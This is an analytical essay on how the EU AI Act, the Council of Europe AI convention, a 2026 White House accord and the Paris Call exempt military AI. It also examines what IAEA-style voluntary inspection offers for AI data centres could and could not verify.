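The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded only AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The member governments wanted to exclude defence and national security as well, and France reportedly pressed hardest. The European Parliament kept to the narrower exclusion. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, lists the Act's scope among the points on which the lawmakers disagreed.

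The European Parliament, the member governments and the Commission settled the AI Act's national security exclusion late in their three-way talks, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*. The final clause includes the governments' longer list of purposes and keeps the word "exclusively" from the Commission's proposal. The recital still resembles the governments' version, which may explain why it doesn't quite match the clause.

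The recital justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that international law already governs defence. International law does govern how armies use weapons, and the main treaty on the subject, the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, also requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. But each government carries out this check itself, so neither international law nor the AI Act provides for outside testing of military AI.

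Verfassungsblog also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate national security from public security, which the Act does cover. Suppose the police and an intelligence service share a facial recognition system. A search for a burglar is police work and a search for a foreign spy is national security, but a search for a suspected terrorist could be either.

The courts may have to decide how far the AI Act's exclusion reaches. In 2020 the European Court of Justice held, in cases about phone and internet records, that a government cannot avoid EU law simply by invoking national security. A future ruling could bring the AI Act into line with those cases, but the judges would have less freedom than they had in the Jason case because this time lawmakers wrote the exclusion into the law.

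### Defence and national security in the Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that join promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 treats military and security work in two different ways:

- **National defence** is outside the treaty. A government has no decision to make about it.
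- **National security** is optional. A government need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions.

A missile guidance system is therefore automatically excluded from the treaty. An intelligence agency's program for sifting emails is excluded only if the government chooses to exclude it, and even then the agency has to respect people's existing rights. The treaty does not define national security or appoint anyone to check a government's claim that it is at stake.

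The European Commission (2025), in its proposal that the EU join the Council of Europe's AI treaty, traces the defence clause to the organisation's Statute, which has excluded defence from its work since 1949, so no government had to ask for the clause. Which governments asked for the national security clause is less clear, because they drafted the text in a group that campaigners could not attend. The United States had requested that arrangement. The EU, at least, had a reason to want the clause, since its governments were seeking a similar one in the AI Act.

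Campaigners objected while the text was still being negotiated. ECNL (2023), a European group that works on civil society law, pointed out that older human rights treaties still apply where national security is at stake. They let governments restrict certain rights to protect it, provided that the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. A government therefore has to justify each restriction, which it would not have to do under an exclusion.

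*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the final clause a "blanket exemption" that applies to companies as well as government agencies. That seems right for the treaty's new duties, such as assessing an AI system's risks and putting it under independent oversight. It is less accurate for people's rights, because someone whose emails an agency reads can still rely on the European Convention on Human Rights if the agency's country belongs to it.

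The treaty also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with rights or democracy. A company's most capable unreleased model might therefore fall outside the treaty even if it had no military purpose. Each country sets up its own overseer for the activities the treaty does cover. A conference of the member governments follows up on how they apply the treaty, but there are no international inspections.

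### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and executives from six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" here means AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the document is two pages long, including one page of signatures.

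The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

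None of the four layers mentions government customers, classified networks or military use, either to include or to exclude them. This omission matters because the same industry supplies the armed forces. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The directive, which concerns AI in national security, is separate from the Accord.

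On a plain reading, a company that puts a frontier model on a classified network is still deploying it, so its controls should apply there. Auditing those controls is difficult because someone without a security clearance could check the company's tests for biological or chemical risks, but could not observe the monitoring in operation on a classified network. Nothing in the four layers obliges the government to give an auditor access.

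The wording would also allow much military work. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the promise that models will not hack into systems "in unintended ways". This would not rule out a model breaking into a foreign power grid on the armed forces' orders, because its users would have intended it to do so.

Only companies that sign the Accord take on duties under it. It would not apply to a frontier model trained by the Pentagon, a national laboratory or a defence contractor that had not signed. The auditors' reports go to the company's board, so other governments would see them only if the company or the US government shared them.

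The Accord has no enforcement mechanism either. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the agreement a start. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, according to Mascellino. Those standards would be an obvious place to specify what happens on classified networks.

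The US government also has its own arrangement for reviewing frontier models, under an executive order of 2 June 2026. On 9 September, a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to release the framework for these reviews, which was still unpublished (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Foreign governments would have reason to doubt the reviews even if they could read the framework, because the US government is also a military customer for the models.

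### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate".

That phrase does not exclude military or classified models, but it leaves open whether the promise covers them. A company could decide that outside testing was inappropriate for a model it had built for an army, or for a civilian model it was in a hurry to release. Unless the company explained its decision, outsiders could not tell which reason it had.

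OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. The Accord is firmer about outside scrutiny because, unlike the Paris Call, it does not limit such scrutiny to cases where it is appropriate. However, the Accord's auditor checks the company's controls, whereas an outside tester under the Paris Call could examine the model itself if the company agreed that this was appropriate.

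### Activities, products and choices

These texts keep military work out of view in three ways. The Council of Europe's defence clause excludes an activity, as the Jason ruling did for Euratom. The AI Act mainly excludes products made exclusively for defence, which is closer to Article 84's exclusion of specially processed uranium. The Act also excludes an army's use of ordinary products. The Paris Call's testing promise lets the signatory choose what to show, as a voluntary offer agreement does.

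Suppose a company's model runs a hospital booking service and also helps an air force to plan strikes, and the company has built a second version that only the air force can buy:

| What the rule does | Shared model | Air force's use of it | Air force version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes the activity | Open to checks for its hospital work | Closed | Closed |
| Excludes products made only for defence | Open | Open, unless the rule also excludes military use, as the AI Act does | Closed |
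| Lets the party choose | Open if the party agrees | Open if the party agrees | Open if the party agrees |

A product exclusion is the easiest of these to check from outside. Contracts and sales records can show whether a model has civilian customers, and an overseer can read them without learning the air force's targets. To check an activity exclusion, the overseer would have to know what the air force was doing with the model. The exclusion protects that information, so in practice the overseer would have to rely on the government's account.

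Companies can still get around a product exclusion by selling a separate military version, which costs much less to make for software than for an enrichment plant. A rule could reduce the problem by requiring the company to declare the military version, the civilian model it came from and when the two diverged. The overseer could still test that civilian model.

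## What a voluntary offer for frontier AI could and could not show

A government that kept its military AI secret could still let outside inspectors into some of its civilian data centres, much as the five nuclear-weapon states let the IAEA into some of their civilian plants under voluntary offers. Several authors have drawn on the IAEA to think about AI oversight. They disagree about whether the same inspectors should cover military work, and none bases a proposal on the voluntary offers.

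### AI proposals that draw on the IAEA

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) deliberately exclude militaries from their proposal for an international organisation that would certify countries. National regulators would deal with the companies, and the organisation would check that the regulators upheld minimum standards. Certified countries could refuse to import AI-made goods from uncertified countries or to sell them AI chips.

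Trager and colleagues have practical reasons for starting with civilian AI. Arms control is slow and often fails, while governments were already discussing civilian rules. Companies also built most of the leading models. Trager and colleagues cite estimates that in 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. They still want rules for military AI eventually, and think inspectors could first test their methods on civilian systems.

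Their boundary between civilian and military AI is not entirely clear. They define civilian AI as everything except what a government has built under its direct control for its armed forces, intelligence agencies or other sensitive work. But they also say the distinction depends on how people use the technology. A company's model that an air force uses to plan strikes is civilian under their definition, but military if the distinction depends on use.

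*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency that could inspect data centres itself. The agency would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, which would agree on standards and begin checking compliance before any inspections took place. Only countries that followed the agency's rules could import large numbers of the most advanced chips.

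Belfield expects such an agency to consist of American allies without China, because of hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to chip export controls and fears of Chinese spying. Access to chips would also be a weak inducement for the United States, since the main suppliers are all in America or allied countries. The proposal therefore puts the most pressure on countries that have neither a chip industry nor a leading AI company.

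*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) covers military as well as civilian AI. One of its two sample rules would govern the training of large models for autonomous weapons. Baker mainly advises building an "initial, incomplete verification system" whose gaps governments could close quickly once they wanted to. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones, which mattered more. But he thought governments would accept less expense and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was still a fairly low priority in 2023.

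*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar view after comparing the IAEA with four other security arrangements. The paper expects countries to accept more openness the more danger they see. It also finds that powerful countries usually get extra influence. For example, 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. Countries can also withdraw their consent, as Wasil notes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024). The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after three years, when a new president disliked its terms.

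*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much stricter. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, on the expectation that such AI would kill everybody, and it makes no exception for militaries. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. The draft's exceptions are for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

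The draft's only concession to national security is that inspectors would adapt their methods to the sensitivity of each site. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, would have reserved seats on the new agency's council but would face the same inspections as everyone else. If Wasil and colleagues are right about how danger affects openness, governments would have to be very frightened to sign the draft.

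Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses whether each of 24 IAEA tools could work for AI. One is a confidential inventory in which an AI developer would list all the hardware at a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body exists to demand or receive it. She mentions voluntary offer agreements but says that explaining how they work is outside her scope.

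Von Knebel's *Case Study* of IAEA safeguards comes closest to drawing a lesson for AI from the nuclear offers. It suggests that American acceptance of inspections showed other countries they could accept them without losing out commercially, and that a leading AI company could set the same example. Britain's ONR likewise says the nuclear offers were made to calm commercial fears. But a company that volunteers for oversight is different from a government that opens some data centres and closes others. The scheme below, inferred from the nuclear agreements, sets out what such a government might offer. None of these sources proposes it.

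### From a list of data centres to a notice of withdrawal

Suppose a government with leading AI companies signs an agreement like INFCIRC/288, the American agreement with the IAEA. The government lists the data centres that do no work of direct national security significance, and it alone decides what that phrase means. An international AI agency then chooses which of the listed sites to inspect.

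The agreement would need an agency that other governments trusted, but two rivals usually inspect each other themselves. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, finds that treaties between two parties use the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many members use an institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time, about ten times the rate for two-party treaties. A deal between only the United States and China might therefore send each country's inspectors to the other's data centres, which would be hard to accept because of fears of spying.

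At a selected site, inspectors would start with the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how they could count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. The sum works as it does for uranium:

missing chips = opening stock + deliveries − removals − chips found

If a site starts the year with 290,000 chips, receives 20,000 and sends away 10,000, inspectors should find exactly 300,000. Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they don't leave residue in pipes and each one can have its own serial number.

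Uranium in a sealed drum does nothing, however, while a chip that never leaves its rack can train any model its owner likes. So the agency would also need an account of computing time:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − declared work − idle time

Over 30 days, 300,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. The operator would declare how many went to training models, how many went to serving customers, and how many went unused. Inspectors could compare these figures with the site's electricity use. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips, and a slow reply suggests that the chip is doing undeclared work. Under the draft treaty, the agency could also rerun some of the declared work on its own computers and check whether the results matched.

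*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special hardware in the data centres and build a shared facility that could check the data centres' work without exposing it. The owner would have to trust that this equipment leaked nothing, and the inspectors would have to trust that nobody had rigged it. The information barriers that scientists built for inspecting warhead components raised the same two concerns.

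Small errors in the time account could matter a great deal. One percent of 216 million chip-hours is about 2.2 million. If an H100 runs at 40 percent of its top speed, the lost time is enough for this much computing:

2.16 million chip-hours × 1.43 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour = about 3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is three times the largest training run the draft treaty would permit, but only 3 percent of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which several governments had begun to apply extra scrutiny, according to Belfield. The agency would need its own version of the IAEA's significant quantity and would have to keep lowering the figure. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs is fairly stable, but Trager and colleagues note that better algorithms can drastically cut the computing needed for a model of a given ability.

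The last part of the mechanism is withdrawal. Under the American nuclear terms, the government could move 50,000 chips to an undisclosed site by notifying the agency. It would not have to give a reason, and inspectors could not follow the chips. The draft treaty is much stricter. It requires 14 days' notice of any chip transfer and lets inspectors watch. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and let the agency remove or disable its large chip clusters.

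A government might also want to withdraw computing time from inspection while leaving the chips in place. It could declare that 20 million chip-hours next month were for national security, and inspectors would have to ignore whatever ran during them. The nuclear agreements have no rule for this, because uranium that goes to a weapons programme has to leave the civilian plant.

### Ten sites, seven listed, two inspected

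Suppose a country has ten large AI data centres with 2 million chips between them, each as powerful as an H100. The government lists seven of the sites, which hold 1 million chips in total, and leaves out the three that hold the rest. The agency has the resources to inspect two sites and picks the largest on the list, which have 300,000 and 250,000 chips.

share of listed computing = 550,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 55 percent

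share of all computing at the ten sites = 550,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 27.5 percent

| Sites | Chips | Share of the total | What the agency learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inspected | 550,000 | 27.5% | Whether the chips and computing time match the accounts |
| 5 listed but not inspected | 450,000 | 22.5% | Their names, or their unverified accounts if the agreement follows the British model |
| 3 not listed | 1,000,000 | 50% | Nothing from the government |

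The number of sites inspected is a poor guide to the share of computing covered. If the agency moved on to the two smallest listed sites, with 60,000 and 40,000 chips, it would still be inspecting two sites out of ten but only 5 percent of the computing.

The agency can work out the 55 percent from the government's list, but to calculate the 27.5 percent it needs to know how many chips the other three sites hold, which may be possible. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are. Suppose they estimate from the buildings and power lines that the three sites hold between 800,000 and 1.2 million chips. The inspected share would then be between 25 and 31 percent, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

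Smaller sites are harder to find. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage thinks it may be quite feasible to track the world's ten largest data centres but much harder to track the top hundred. If this country also had dozens of small sites, the true share would be below 27.5 percent, and outsiders might not know by how much.

If both inspected sites pass, the agency can say that their chips stayed in place or left with proper notice, and that the declared work accounts for the computing time within the margin of error. These findings don't cover what ran at the other eight sites. If the largest unlisted site has 500,000 chips, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six days at the speed assumed earlier. The government could train a very capable model there without changing the agency's findings.

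The coverage can also shrink without anyone breaking the agreement. If the government adds 2 million chips at unlisted sites the next year, the two listed sites will still pass inspection, but they will hold less than 14 percent of the country's computing. This is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor can run for decades, but AI companies have to keep buying new chips to compete, so a list that nobody updates would soon consist mostly of old equipment.

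### Copied models and shared data centres

AI is in some ways easier to inspect than nuclear technology. Large data centres are expensive and hard to hide, and only a few companies can make their most important parts. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each type of equipment controlled by the main group of nuclear exporters has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

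The trained model is a much worse fit. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, a large set of numbers that anyone with access can copy. Removing plutonium from a plant leaves less of it there, but copying the weights leaves the original in place, and the accounts of chips and computing time still balance. Trager and colleagues point out that people can move such files over the internet or on ordinary storage devices.

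Inspectors might watch a company train a model from beginning to end at one of the two open sites. The army could then copy the model to a closed site and train it further on classified data. Running a finished model takes far less computing than creating one, so the closed site would not need to be very large. The inspectors' account of the original training would be correct, but other governments would learn nothing from it about what the army had done with the model. Brundage wants inspectors to check that nobody carries weights out of a data centre on a thumb drive. That could help prevent theft, but it would do little to stop a government with a legal right to the copy.

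Civilian and military users can also share a data centre and even the same chips, which might run a hospital's booking service in the morning and an air force's planning software in the afternoon. At Marcoule, the French nuclear site, inspectors could at least deal with one workshop or batch of fuel at a time. Britain normally gave ten days' notice before withdrawing nuclear material, but a data centre can change customers almost at once. Brundage suggests that some important and dangerous changes in AI might take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he says nobody knows yet.

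One answer is to separate military and civilian users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, where inspectors might see secrets. This would make civilian sites easier to inspect, but under a voluntary offer it would also give the government a clear reason to leave every military site out of the offer. A government could go further and call all its AI data centres military. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions that some agreements might treat them that way because of the threats they could pose. If the agreement also exempted military facilities, the government would have no AI data centres left to offer.

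AI training also has no stage that marks the result as military. Under Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty, inspections stop covering uranium once its special processing for defence begins, but a company can train a general model without knowing whether its customers will be hospitals or armies. Extra training on classified data is the closest equivalent, but by then the model may already have most of the abilities that worry other governments. The boundary between civilian and military models would have to depend on the owner, the customer or the declared purpose, as the EU AI Act's exclusion does, and a government can change any of these on paper.

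Inspectors would also have trouble judging what they found. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) says that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, but that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen. An inspector with honest accounts could confirm that a company trained the model it declared, but could not be sure that the model was safe.

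### Reassuring competitors or preventing dangerous training

The American and British nuclear offers had the modest aim of reassuring commercial competitors. Inspectors could do that by visiting a few competitive plants, and it mattered little that they never saw a weapons factory.

AI oversight may have the more ambitious purpose of preventing anyone from training a dangerous model. A model that escaped human control or helped someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if an army had trained it, so for this purpose a closed site matters as much as an open one. In the example above, the government would give the agency no information about half of the computing that might produce such a model.

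But partial oversight could reveal more in AI than in the nuclear case. The nuclear-weapon states did most of their weapons work in government plants, so civilian inspections missed the most dangerous activity. Companies, by contrast, build most of the leading AI models, and Trager and colleagues expected serious risks to appear first in civilian AI. If that is still true, an agency with access to the right commercial data centres could watch the most advanced training in the country.

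The agency's access would depend on where companies chose to train their models. Several of them already supply the US armed forces, and a government could pay them to do their most advanced work at an exempt site. Partial oversight is therefore most useful while the civilian sector is ahead of exempt military work, and the agency might not find out if that changed.

### The case for starting with part of the industry

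A partial offer could make inspections fairer for companies in other countries. Belfield admits that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent rules that limited their access to chips. Their companies would be in much the same position as West German ones in 1967, with inspectors at their own sites and none at their American competitors'. An American offer to open similar data centres to inspection would address that complaint, and it might not cost much. Nuclear inspections added very little to Exxon's costs, and Baker roughly estimates that inspecting large-scale AI training would cost about the same as nuclear inspections, or less.

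Parity can fade once other countries have signed, as it did under the American nuclear agreement, which weakens this argument. Von Knebel credits the wide acceptance of IAEA safeguards partly to their "non-discriminatory approach", but countries without nuclear weapons have complained about discrimination since the 1960s. An AI agreement could address this by setting a minimum share of computing to be inspected in the United States. If inspectors covered 30 percent of the computing in Saudi Arabia, for example, they would also have to cover at least 30 percent in the United States.

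An early offer would also give inspectors some practice. Nobody has run an international inspection system for AI data centres, and commercial sites would be a sensible place to find out which cameras, seals and software work. The IAEA got similar benefits from China's new reactor design. Practice at a commercial site would not teach inspectors how to work around classified programs, but it would let them test their equipment before using it at a more sensitive site.

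The best argument for a partial offer is that governments could widen it later. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. An existing agreement can also be extended quickly. Under the American one, inspectors reached the surplus weapons uranium at Oak Ridge within a year of President Clinton's offer, without a new treaty.

Yet the five voluntary offers are a poor example of the growth Baker describes. Nearly sixty years after President Johnson's speech, the IAEA inspects about ten facilities in the five countries. Inspections expanded far more in countries that had a duty to accept them, and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme was a major reason. A government making a voluntary offer can also remove facilities from its list, as the United States did with the Portsmouth centrifuge plant. An AI agreement would be a better foundation if the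 government could add data centres freely but needed the agency's consent to remove one. The Trilateral Initiative's planners wanted a similar rule for surplus plutonium, but governments never adopted it.

### False assurance and work at exempt sites

Partial inspections can create false confidence. Before 1991 the IAEA judged its work by how many of its inspection goals it met. According to von Knebel, it met 100 percent of them in Iraq while Iraq was secretly trying to build a bomb. Baker writes that inspections of declared sites also missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. He finds no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, which suggests that inspections protected the sites they covered and that governments that cheated did so elsewhere.

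A minister whose country had two AI data centres under inspection could easily tell the public that its AI was "under international supervision". The agency could make this harder by publishing, alongside its conclusion, the share of computing it had checked and an estimate of the computing it had not. Readers would find the headline "inspectors checked about 27 percent" much less comforting than "no problems found".

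The agency also could not assume that the exempt sites had good controls of their own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence out of its survey partly because governments often don't publish their defence rules, and outsiders can't tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist.

The more serious danger is that inspections would push risky work into the exempt sites. If inspections delayed training or threatened trade secrets, a company with a defence contract would have a reason to train its most advanced model at an exempt site. If it did, the offer would make the most dangerous work harder to see. The nuclear record offers little evidence of how likely this is, because the five states already did their weapons work outside inspection when they made their offers.

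Inspectors would notice if a company moved many chips out of an open site, and a large withdrawal would be a useful warning even if the company gave no reason. But they would not notice new chips that went straight from the factory to a closed site. To detect those, the agency would need records from the companies that make and buy chips. Belfield suggests that a registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The draft treaty would go further and monitor the chip factories.

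In the ten-site example, a registry might show that the country had received 2 million chips. The agency could subtract the million at listed sites and see that another million were elsewhere. The government could still hide what those chips were used for, but not how many there were. No voluntary offer gives the IAEA a comparable figure for nuclear material that a government keeps outside inspection.

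A great power might refuse because the total would give rivals an idea of its military computing. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was at least as sensitive. But they did so under treaties that limited both sides' weapons, whereas a government making a voluntary offer would give up information without getting any such limit in return.
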